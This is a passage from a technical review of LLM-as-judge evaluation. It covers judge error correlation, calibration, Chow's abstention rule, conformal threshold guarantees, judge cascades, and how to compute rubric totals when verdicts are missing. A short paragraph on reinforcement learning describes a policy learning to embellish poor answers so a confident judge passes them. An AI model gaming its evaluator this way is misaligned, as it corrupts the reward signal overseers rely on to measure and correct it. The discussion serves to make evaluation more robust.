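Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which gave the panel an effective number of about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent per judge, but its errors correlated at 0.56, so its effective number was 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The formula measures independent evidence and doesn't predict accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was correct slightly less often than that of the three strong judges.

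Hossain and colleagues' panel compared pairs of responses. Peng and colleagues found that judges' errors overlapped less on single criteria. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding tasks. If overlap means the number of errors two judges shared divided by the number that either made, independent errors at these judges' accuracies would overlap by about 4 and 7 percent. The judges were therefore more independent than Hossain and colleagues' panel suggests, but not fully independent. Some of their disagreement came from differences in strictness. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated a condition as a requirement when it was optional or had never arisen. Disagreement among judges can therefore be a sign that a criterion doesn't apply.

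A single model can also imitate a panel of people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, called this method simulated annotators. They take $K$ example judgments from each of $N$ people, prompt the judge once with each person's examples and average the probabilities:

$$C_{\text{sim}} = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p\big(y \mid x;\ \text{examples from person } j\big).$$

With five people and five examples each, the method needs five calls and 25 human judgments. The results are dated, since they come from GPT-4-turbo and weaker models. On one set of response pairs, the method lowered the ECE from 0.217 for plain token probability to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. However, examples with random labels brought the ECE down to 0.113, so most of the improvement in calibration came from varying the prompt and only a little from imitating real people.

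Low confidence may mean that people would disagree about a criterion or that the judge doesn't know what they would say. Lail separates the two. Let $p$ be the distribution of verdicts that people would give, $m$ the current estimate of it and $y$ one further person's verdict. With $H$ for entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and highest for an even split,

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y;\,p).$$

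The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among people, and the second is ignorance about people's views. More labels can reduce only the second. In the dice experiment, the estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's error and only 0.08 with true disagreement. On real human labels, the method assigned the judge about the same level of trust on every item, so its ability to identify items with high ignorance remains unproven outside the simulation.

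### Probes of a judge's internal states

A probe is a small model that reads another model's internal activations. Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from a judge's activations at the last token whether its verdict was correct. With $\hat y_i$ for the predicted probability and $y_i$ for the outcome, the training minimized the Brier score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2.$$

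The probe adds almost no computation to a verdict, but it requires access to the judge's internals and a set of labelled verdicts, and a retrained judge may need a new probe. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned as a judge, the probe's ECE on correctness tasks was 0.018, compared with 0.074 for stated confidence and 0.128 for voting among ten samples. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the order reversed. The probe's confidence estimates were too low, and its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.078 for stated confidence and 0.031 for voting.

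With the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge on JudgeBench, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.077 rather than 0.145, but it was no better at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones, since both signals had an AUROC of 0.58. The probe would therefore be no more useful than stated confidence for deciding which verdicts to withhold.

What a probe detects is also uncertain. *Auditing the Judge* points out that a judge's beliefs and the truth usually coincide in the training data, so a successful probe may have learned either. A probe that has learned the beliefs will miss cases where the judge is confidently wrong. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) obtained a better abstention signal from internal states than from the judge's output. But the gains shrank along with the accuracy of a probe given only response length, so length may explain some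 of the gains.

Evaluators can use several signals together. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) trains a classifier that combines stated confidence, label probabilities and agreement among samples into one calibrated confidence estimate.

### Differences between kinds of criteria

How much an evaluator can trust a verdict also depends on what the criterion asks. Peng and colleagues sorted criteria for research reports by the ability they require. The table gives the accuracy of four judges in percent, calculated as the average of their accuracy on met criteria and their accuracy on unmet criteria.

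| Judge | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.9 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 88.0 |

All four judges did well on format criteria, but three did worse on logic and facts. Some judges did even worse on criteria about an agent's use of tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 percent on format in reports but 72 percent on tool use in coding tasks, where the record it had to check averaged 49,000 tokens.

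Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preference, so their results leave out tone. Pan and colleagues expect tone and helpfulness to be harder to judge than format. Rao and Callison-Burch found mixed evidence in CHARM-100, their set of chatbot conversations. Their judge matched the reference on 87 percent of verdicts on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but on only 38 to 58 percent of ratings on graded scales. However, most of the mismatched ratings were off by only one step, and naturalness, which is close to tone, had the highest chance-corrected agreement of all the criteria. The number of steps on the scale may matter as much as the quality being judged. Deng and colleagues likewise found that agreement with experts fell as the scale became finer.

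These figures describe accuracy, and a judge's confidence may not change with its accuracy from one kind of criterion to another. Suppose a judge reports 0.9 confidence on every verdict and is correct on 97 percent of format checks and 83 percent of tone checks. If there are equal numbers of each, the pooled accuracy is 90 percent and the pooled ECE is 0. Measured separately, each kind has an ECE of 0.07, because the judge is underconfident about format and overconfident about tone.

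## Setting the threshold and escalating hard cases

Once verdicts have confidence scores, the evaluator has to decide how much confidence is enough. That depends on the cost of a wrong verdict compared with the cost of having none. In the earlier example, a human check cost a tenth as much as a wrong verdict, so the evaluator accepted verdicts with confidence above 0.9. C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970, in a paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

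### Chow's rule

Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a correct verdict 0 and an abstention $c$. If the judge's confidence is $p$, giving the verdict costs $1-p$ on average. The judge should therefore give it when

$$1-p \le c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 1-c.$$

If the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for a wrong verdict, the judge should never abstain on a met-or-unmet criterion, because the more likely of the two verdicts always has a probability of at least 0.5. This rule assumes the judge's confidence is calibrated.

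False passes and false fails often do different amounts of harm. In a rubric for medical advice, passing a dangerous response usually does more harm than failing a good one. Suppose a false pass has a loss of 1, a false fail 0.5 and an abstention 0.2, and let $q$ be the probability that the response deserves a pass.

| Decision | Expected cost | Cheaper than abstaining when |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | $1-q$ | $q > 0.8$ |
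| Fail | $0.5q$ | $q < 0.4$ |
| Abstain | 0.2 | |

The judge should abstain when $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. It should pass a response only with at least 80 percent confidence and fail one only with at least 60 percent, so a single confidence threshold would be wrong for one of the two verdicts. In general, if the losses from a false pass, a false fail and an abstention are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the judge should abstain when $q$ is between $c/b$ and $1-c/a$. This range disappears when $c$ is at least $ab/(a+b)$, which is one third in the example. On a penalty criterion, "unmet" is the pass, so a wrong "unmet" has the higher loss.

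Many evaluators escalate abstained cases to a stronger judge or a person. The loss from abstaining, $c$, is then the fee for the second opinion plus the expected loss from its errors. Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1. If the fee is equivalent to 0.05 and the second judge gets 15 percent of the escalated cases wrong, $c$ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. The evaluator should measure that error rate on escalated cases, since they are usually harder than average. If nobody resolves the abstention, the loss depends on how the missing verdict affects the total score.

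### Risk and coverage

Often nobody can say what a wrong verdict costs. The evaluator can instead look at how many errors each possible threshold would let through. Research on selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener put on a formal footing in 2010, describes a threshold by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict, and risk is the error rate among those verdicts. (Selective accuracy is 1 minus the risk.) Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The invented set of 100 verdicts from the discussion of calibration gives three points on such a curve:

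| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong verdicts among those accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 21 of 90 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 26 of 100 | 26% |

Abstaining helps this judge little, because withholding 40 percent of its verdicts lowers the risk only from 26 to 20 percent. If its confidence ranked the verdicts perfectly, it could give 74 percent of them without an error. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the risk would stay near 26 percent at any coverage. Calibration doesn't affect the risk-coverage curve, which depends only on the order of the verdicts by confidence.

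An evaluator can set a maximum risk and choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage without exceeding that limit. But the measured risk comes from a limited number of labelled cases, so a threshold can meet the limit by luck and still exceed it on new cases.

### A guaranteed rate of agreement with people

Jung and colleagues, who proposed the simulated-annotator confidence estimate above, also designed a threshold search that accounts for chance. Their judges compare two responses, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches the preference of most human annotators. The user chooses $\alpha$, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and $\delta$, the acceptable chance of exceeding that rate.

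The method needs a calibration set of human-labelled cases, 500 in the main experiments, from the same source as the cases to be judged. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each. The search starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step the judge accepts $n$ calibration cases and disagrees with people on $k$ of them. Instead of relying on the observed rate $k/n$, the method computes an upper bound on the true rate:

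$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would occur with probability at least $\delta$. The search stops when the bound exceeds $\alpha$ and keeps the last threshold that passed.

With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, if the judge accepts 100 calibration cases and disagrees with people on 5, the bound is about 9.1 percent and the threshold passes. One more disagreement raises the bound to just over 10 percent, and the threshold fails. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted cases to pass.

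Because the search follows a fixed order, it can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the judge's accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate of at least $1-\alpha$. Trying many thresholds and picking the best would give bad thresholds many chances to pass by luck.

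The method extends to a cascade of judges, from cheap to expensive. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, all outdated now. They calibrated the cheapest judge first, removed the cases it accepted, and calibrated the next judge on the rest. Each of the three threshold searches uses an error level of $\delta/3$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the cascade abstains.

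The researchers randomly split the data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times. The table shows results for pairs of summaries when the target was 90 percent agreement.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold fixed at 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

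When the threshold was set using the observed error rate, GPT-4 missed the target in more than half the runs. The cascade met the target in nine out of ten runs with coverage only two points lower, and its two cheaper models handled over half of the cases it judged.

The savings depend on how confidence is estimated. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85 percent agreement with people, the cascade with five simulated annotators covered 63.2 percent of cases but cost 2.8 times as much as judging every case once with GPT-4. With one simulated annotator, it covered 60.9 percent at about two thirds of the GPT-4 cost. A cascade without GPT-4 reached 80 percent agreement on 68.3 percent of cases at an eighth of the GPT-4 cost, while GPT-4 judging every case agreed with people 77.8 percent of the time.

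Annotators also agreed less on the cases where the cascade abstained. On average, 82% of them chose the majority answer on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases it judged. Some abstentions therefore probably reflect real differences of opinion, which a stronger judge can't resolve.

### Later methods

*Trust or Escalate* is the starting point for several methods of 2026. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn any confidence score into a guarantee with the help of labelled cases. The labelled and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. With $k$ errors among $n$ accepted calibration cases, SCOPE requires

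$$k - \alpha n \le -1.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, SCOPE allows one error for every ten accepted cases, but reserves one of the allowed errors for the next, unseen case. It then chooses the threshold with the highest coverage among those that meet this condition.

With 100 accepted cases, SCOPE allows 9 errors, while Jung and colleagues' earlier method allows 5. SCOPE allows more because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate within $\alpha$ on average over many calibration sets, whereas the earlier method keeps it within $\alpha$ for any one calibration set with probability $1-\delta$. The stricter guarantee is more useful to an evaluator who calibrates once and then grades a whole benchmark.

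In Badshah and colleagues' tests with a 10 percent error limit, the average error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent, but coverage varied much more. On MT-Bench, it was 25 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 54 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. With a 5 percent limit, the two models judged only 2 and 7 percent of cases, so a judge can satisfy the guarantee but decide too few cases to be useful. SCOPE covers comparisons of two responses, and Badshah and colleagues leave other formats to later work, but the condition needs only verdicts marked right or wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidates by first finding a shortlist that very probably contains the best response. The method then picks one only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

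*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested a cascade of current models. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. It costs 0.36 percent as much as GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge in the cascade. The cascade accepts JEV's most probable verdict if its probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the case without access to JEV's output. Every case gets a verdict, so the aim is accuracy within two points of GPT-6's rather than a fixed rate of agreement with people.

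| Test cases | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Two new sets, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The first two rows use a threshold of 0.9. For the new sets, the researchers chose the procedure in advance, labelled 100 pairs from each and got thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. JEV was weak on these sets, so the cascade escalated most of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

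Across 4,850 public test items in these data, JEV was 67.7 percent accurate where its confidence was below 0.9, and GPT-6 was 75.0 percent accurate on the same items. Escalating 100 such verdicts to GPT-6 therefore increases the number correct by about seven. At the study's prices, a GPT-6 call on these items costs roughly one cent, so by Chow's reasoning escalation pays when a correct verdict is worth more than about 15 cents.

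Li and colleagues simulated many small sets of labels and, for each, chose the cheapest threshold whose measured accuracy loss stayed within two points. The true loss exceeded two points in 40 to 50 percent of trials. With about 100 labels, requiring a 95 percent lower confidence bound on the accuracy difference to stay within the limit cut that rate to about 5 percent. The bound is approximate and does not provide a conformal guarantee.

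Both studies used mostly pairs of responses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cascades on 5,003 verdicts about single criteria and found less to gain. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, a cascade from JEV to an inexpensive language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. With more expensive models as the second judge, the largest gain was 1.7 points over the best single judge of either price class. On JEV's most confident errors, 96 percent of the other judges' verdicts repeated JEV's answer, compared with about 50 percent if errors were independent. A cascade doesn't escalate such cases, and escalating them would rarely have helped. For rubric grading, the main benefit of a cascade is lower cost at similar accuracy.

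### Limits of the guarantees

A guarantee for the average verdict doesn't necessarily hold for each criterion. The judge in the earlier example reports 0.9 for every format and tone check. With a threshold of 0.9, it would satisfy a 10 percent limit on risk, even though 17 percent of its tone verdicts are wrong.

Li and colleagues chose one threshold for a cascade that escalates pairs from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol, using a mixed set of 96 pairs, only 32 of them from the harder JudgeBench. On new pairs, the cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench. In their simulations with about 100 labels, using a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced the chance of losing more than two points from about 5 percent to 0.6 percent.

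Calibrating every criterion separately would be the direct remedy, but it requires many labels. With Jung and colleagues' test at $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, each criterion needs at least 22 accepted cases even if the judge makes no errors, so a rubric of 20 criteria needs at least 440. If a model writes a new rubric for each prompt, a criterion may appear only once. The evaluator then has to calibrate by type, for instance with one threshold for factual criteria and another for tone.

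A limit on the error rate of single verdicts also doesn't guarantee the same error rate for the total score. If a judge gives verdicts on 14 criteria and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, a response has 1.4 wrong verdicts on average. If the errors are independent, only 23 percent of responses have none. The effect on the score depends on the weights of the affected criteria and on whether the errors cancel out.

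The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on the outputs of some chatbots and judging those of others. The cascade still reached its target in more than 90 percent of runs at every level tested, though coverage fell from 72 to 32 percent as the target rose from 80 to 90 percent.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because it moves the policy toward responses that the judge passes, including confident mistakes that may have been rare in the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues name strategic behavior by models as a threat to their guarantee, and Li and colleagues' results suggest what it might look like. Among verdicts in which JEV had at least 0.9 confidence, 1.5 percent were wrong when the better answer was written more elaborately, compared with 7.9 percent when the worse answer was. A policy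 that learned to embellish poor answers could therefore raise the error rate while the judge's confidence stayed high. To detect and correct this, an evaluator would have to label a random sample of accepted verdicts periodically during training and recalibrate.

For some material, no confidence threshold works. When JEV judged free-form responses without reference text, its average confidence was 0.91, but it was right only 53.5 percent of the time. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating correct judgments from incorrect ones. The AUROC was only 0.57 on pairs that tested explicit formatting instructions, a common kind of rubric criterion.

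### Telling the model the threshold

The methods so far apply the threshold outside the judge. An evaluator could instead prompt the judge to abstain below, say, 90 percent confidence, or train it with rewards that make abstaining worthwhile.

A common reward scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out, this implies a fixed threshold. A model that is correct with probability $p$ earns on average

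$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

by answering, which is more than 0 only when $p$ exceeds 0.5. That can make sense for a model answering open questions, whose best guess may well have a probability below 0.5. On a met-or-unmet criterion, the likelier verdict never does, so the same rewards would give a judge no reason to abstain. For a threshold of $t$, the reward for abstaining has to be $2t-1$, or 0.8 for a threshold of 0.9. Alternatively, abstaining can stay at 0 if a wrong verdict costs $t/(1-t)$, which is 9 for the same threshold.

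Models may not follow such a rule when it is only stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answering 1,000 short trivia questions, not on judging. The prompts offered 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

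The models misjudged their own knowledge, and they also nearly ignored the threshold when Moon showed them a candidate answer and told them the probability that it was correct. Asked whether to give the answer or abstain, they scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models may do better. In an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues, who proposed this scoring rule, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored worse than a model that always abstains.

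LLM judges may not behave the same way, but an evaluator can check by running the judge at several stated thresholds. Coverage should fall as the threshold rises, and the judge should never decide a case at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. It is safer to ask the judge for a verdict and a confidence score and let software apply the threshold, because coverage then can't rise with the threshold. The scores still need calibration on suitable data. When Moon calibrated an external threshold of this kind on one trivia set and applied it to another, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line.

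### Essays in Texas and alerts at MagicSchool

Texas sends uncertain cases to people when it scores written answers in STAAR, its state school tests. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the automated scoring engine learns from 3,000 responses that people scored in two rounds. According to the Texas Education Agency, the engine scores every response first, and at least 25 percent then go to human scorers. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide for Texas schools, explains that these include responses on which the engine has low confidence. They also include responses with a "condition code", which marks a response as, for example, blank, too short, off topic or in another language. The codes separate unusual responses from ordinary ones that are hard to score. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next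 year.

The agency's evaluation, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine scored low-confidence responses poorly and concluded that the threshold was selecting the right responses. That finding doesn't show how accurate the engine is when it is confident. A random sample is more informative about that, and the agency reports that every test item met its criteria on such a sample. Some districts were not convinced. According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, about a third of the scores Dallas submitted for rescoring went up. A district has reason to submit scores that look too low, so this isn't an estimate of the engine's overall error rate.

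MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem: too many alerts. Its judges look for faults in AI responses, such as unsafe content or false claims, and analysts review what they flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company reduced false alarms. For most faults, the same judge now grades a response up to five times, and analysts get an alert only if the response fails every time. Grading stops as soon as the response passes once, which keeps the cost low. A response that fails at least once before passing goes into a lower-priority record, which works much like an abstention.

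Suppose a judge wrongly fails a good response 10 percent of the time and correctly fails a bad one 90 percent of the time. If runs were independent, requiring all three runs to fail a response would reduce wrongful fails to 0.1 percent, but it would also catch only 73 percent of bad responses. In Chow's terms, this rule suits a setting where a false alarm does more harm than a missed fault. Rohlfs and colleagues consider it appropriate for their after-the-fact review queue, but not for moderation that must protect users in real time.

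On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of alerts fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6 to 49 percent. However, the two audits of the alerts used different procedures, and the team had tuned the system on the same test cases. The judges also caught all 570 severe faults in a separate set, but these were deliberately unambiguous, and the company didn't measure how many milder faults the new system misses.

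Unanimity also accounts for only part of the improvement, because the company changed some judge models and made many rubrics more lenient at the same time. Two judges that run only once produced 30 of the 43 remaining correct alerts. The judge that checks whether a response is complete produced 20 of the 45 remaining false alarms, and in each of those, five runs of GPT-5.4 had agreed on the wrong verdict.

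## Ways to compute a total from partial scores

If neither a stronger judge nor a person resolves an abstention, the evaluator must either compute a total without the verdict or not compute one. In the four-criterion example, response X meets A and C, fails D and has no verdict on B, so its total is $0.6 + 0.3\,v_B$. Any rule that returns a single number substitutes some value for $v_B$, even if the formula doesn't show it.

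Suppose the rival response Y now meets D as well as A and B, and fails only C. It scores (4 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.8. X ranks above Y if the value for B is more than two thirds and below Y if it is less.

In the formulas below, $J$ is the set of criteria with a verdict and $M$ is the set without one. The points from existing verdicts total $P = \sum_{i \in J} w_i v_i$, and $W$ is the sum of all positive weights in the rubric. The formulas omit the final clip to between 0 and 1.

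### Rules that give a single number

The skip rule drops the criterion and divides by the positive weight that remains:

$$\text{skip} = \frac{P}{\sum_{i \in J,\; w_i>0} w_i}.$$

X scores 6/7, or 0.86, and ranks first. X would get the same total if it earned the same share of points on B as on the other criteria, since 0.6 + 0.3 · 6/7 is also 0.86. The skip rule is correct if B doesn't apply to the task. It is also reasonable after a failed call, if the failure was unrelated to the quality of the response. If judges abstain more often on criteria that responses fail, skipping inflates the totals.

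Dropping one criterion makes all the others worth more. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* divides 100 points equally among the applicable criteria. The response described earlier had seven applicable criteria and scored 100/7 × 2.5 = 35.71. If one of its three omissions had counted as not applicable, the same response would have scored 100/6 × 2.5 = 41.67.

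Excluding inapplicable criteria can also leave out behavior that should be graded. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, computes its rates only over the clinical dimensions that apply to a case. But if the AI doctor makes a definite recommendation in a dimension marked "not applicable", such as an unnecessary prescription, another judge assesses that recommendation against the case.

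The zero rule gives no points for the criterion and keeps its weight in the denominator:

$$\text{zero} = \frac{P}{W}.$$

X scores 0.60 and Y ranks first. The rule treats B as unmet, which is right when the response itself is why there is nothing to judge. *TeleMedBench* counts an omitted plan as unacceptable if the dimension applies, with a few exceptions such as an elective outpatient referral. *RuACT* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, records every criterion as not present if it cannot extract a usable final answer. Otherwise, an empty reply would satisfy "avoids mentioning apples" and earn points for it.

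Giving an unscored criterion zero points is unfair when the evaluator is the reason it has no score. RCampus' *Unscored rubric criteria*, a help page for a grading tool, states that unscored criteria get zero points and lists two reasons for leaving one unscored. Either the student hasn't done the work, or the teacher is grading only some of the criteria. Zero is fair in the first case, but in the second the student loses points because of the teacher's choice. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, proposes a stricter design in which code checks quotations and a failed check counts as a system error, for which the candidate never loses points.

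The partial-credit rule gives the criterion a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its points:

$$\text{partial} = \frac{P + \lambda \sum_{i \in M} w_i}{W}.$$

With half credit, X scores 0.75 and Y ranks first. The totals are right on average if responses meet a share $\lambda$, by weight, of the criteria on which the judge abstains. That share need not be one half, so the evaluator should estimate it from a sample of abstentions that people have resolved. Half credit suits a vague criterion that about half of careful readers would consider met. The evaluator should also record abstentions separately from the scores, because many rubrics already use 0.5 for a partly met criterion.

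A more flexible version estimates a separate probability $\hat p_i$ for each missing verdict:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{P + \sum_{i \in M} w_i\, \hat p_i}{W}.$$

The estimate can come from the judge's calibrated confidence or from how often similar responses meet the criterion. If 80 percent of the other responses met B, X scores 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.84 and ranks first. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum as its baseline reward and allows any criterion to have a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Estimates suit criteria that have a true verdict the judge can't determine, if there are enough comparable cases. They work better for averages than for single responses. X's true total is either 0.6 or 0.9, so 0.84 must be wrong, and X gets credit for what other responses did.

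The worst-case rule counts an abstained criterion as failed and an abstained penalty as triggered:

$$\text{worst case} = \frac{P + \sum_{i \in M,\; w_i<0} w_i}{W}.$$

X scores 0.60, the same as under the zero rule, because this rubric has no penalties. The worst-case rule suits decisions in which a false pass does much more harm than a false fail, such as whether to release a system that gives medical advice. It estimates average quality poorly because it lowers the score of every response that is hard for the judge to grade.

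### Intervals and minimum coverage

The evaluator can also report the lowest and highest totals that are consistent with the existing verdicts:

$$\left[\frac{P + \sum_{i \in M,\; w_i<0} w_i}{W},\;\; \frac{P + \sum_{i \in M,\; w_i>0} w_i}{W}\right].$$

X's interval runs from 0.60 to 0.90. Y's score of 0.80 lies inside it, so it is unclear which response ranks higher, and a human check of B would settle the order. If Y had scored 0.5 or 1, the order would be clear without B, and the evaluator could skip the check.

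The interval requires no assumption about whether X meets B. It does assume that the other verdicts are correct and that B has a true verdict, so it shouldn't include criteria that don't apply. Its main weakness is that it can be wide. On ResearcherBench, withholding one verdict per question would make the interval for an agent's mean score about as wide as the gap between the top two agents when Claude is the judge. The mean score is also unlikely to fall at either end of the interval, because every withheld verdict in the benchmark would have to be the same.

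Some totals rest on so few verdicts that the evaluator should withhold them. One measure is the share of the rubric's weight that has a verdict:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} |w_i|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The judge decided three of X's four criteria, but $\kappa$ is 0.7 because B has a weight of 3. If the minimum $\kappa$ were 0.8, X would get no total. In a rubric without penalties, the interval's width equals $1-\kappa$, so with this minimum no reported interval would be wider than 0.2. A minimum is most useful when a technical failure removes many verdicts at once, since the evaluator can often fix the fault and run the judge again.

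If the fault can't be fixed, X has no score to include in the benchmark's average. Leaving X out applies the skip rule to whole responses and discards three sound verdicts because one is missing.

### Penalty criteria

The next example adds back E, the penalty of weight −2 for invented citations. The judge can't tell whether one of X's citations is real, so E lacks a verdict, as B does. The estimates in the table assume that 80 percent of other responses met B and 10 percent triggered E. The last column replaces E with a positive criterion of weight 2, "avoids invented citations", which raises the total weight to 12.

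| Rule | Only B missing | B and penalty E missing | B and positive E missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Zero | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Half credit | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Estimate | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Interval | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.90 | 0.50–0.92 |

If the judge can't assess a penalty criterion, the zero rule adds nothing to the numerator, so the penalty isn't applied. X therefore scores 0.60 whether the judge finds no fault with the citation or can't check it. Under the worst-case rule, X loses the two points. Skipping the criterion gives the same score as the zero rule here, because penalties don't count toward the denominator.

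The phrasing of a criterion can also affect the total. A score of s in the penalty version is equivalent to (10s + 2)/12 in the positive version. After this conversion, half credit, the estimate, the worst case and the interval each give the same result in both versions, apart from rounding. The zero rule doesn't, since its penalty score of 0.60 converts to 0.67 but the positive version gives 0.50. The wording of a criterion therefore determines how the zero rule treats unassessed faults.

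In a rubric made only of penalties, where the score starts at 1, the skip rule can give a lower score than the zero rule. Suppose a response triggers a penalty of weight −2 and the judge abstains on another of weight −3. The zero rule gives a score of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Under the skip rule, only the triggered penalty remains, so the score is 1 − 2/2 = 0.

### Essential criteria

Some rubrics have essential criteria that a response must meet to earn any points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a model on questions about images, so that good marks on minor criteria can't make up for a serious failure. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1. The total becomes 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more of them score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise, the total is the usual weighted sum.

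Their judge returns 0, 0.5 or 1 and has no option to abstain. If B were essential and the judge did abstain on it, the rules would lead to very different totals for X:

- Under the skip rule, the gate ignores B and X keeps its 0.86.
- Under the zero and worst-case rules, B closes the gate and X scores 0.
- With half credit, X scores 0.75, because the gate tolerates one partly met essential criterion. A second abstention on an essential criterion would reduce the total to 0.

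Yu and colleagues first rescale each criterion's scores within the group of responses to the same prompt. Depending on the rescaling threshold and the other scores, this can turn a half point into 0 and close the gate.

Estimates also need more care, because X's true total is now either 0.9 or 0. If the probability that X meets B is 0.8, the expected total is 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. Putting 0.8 into the weighted sum gives 0.84, which wrongly ranks X above Y. The evaluator has to multiply the probability that a response passes the gate by its expected total if it does. When an essential criterion has a large effect on the result, escalating the abstention is usually better than filling it in. *TeleMedBench*, for example, fails a whole consultation for one unacceptable label, so a single wrongly counted abstention could make the AI doctor fail the entire case.

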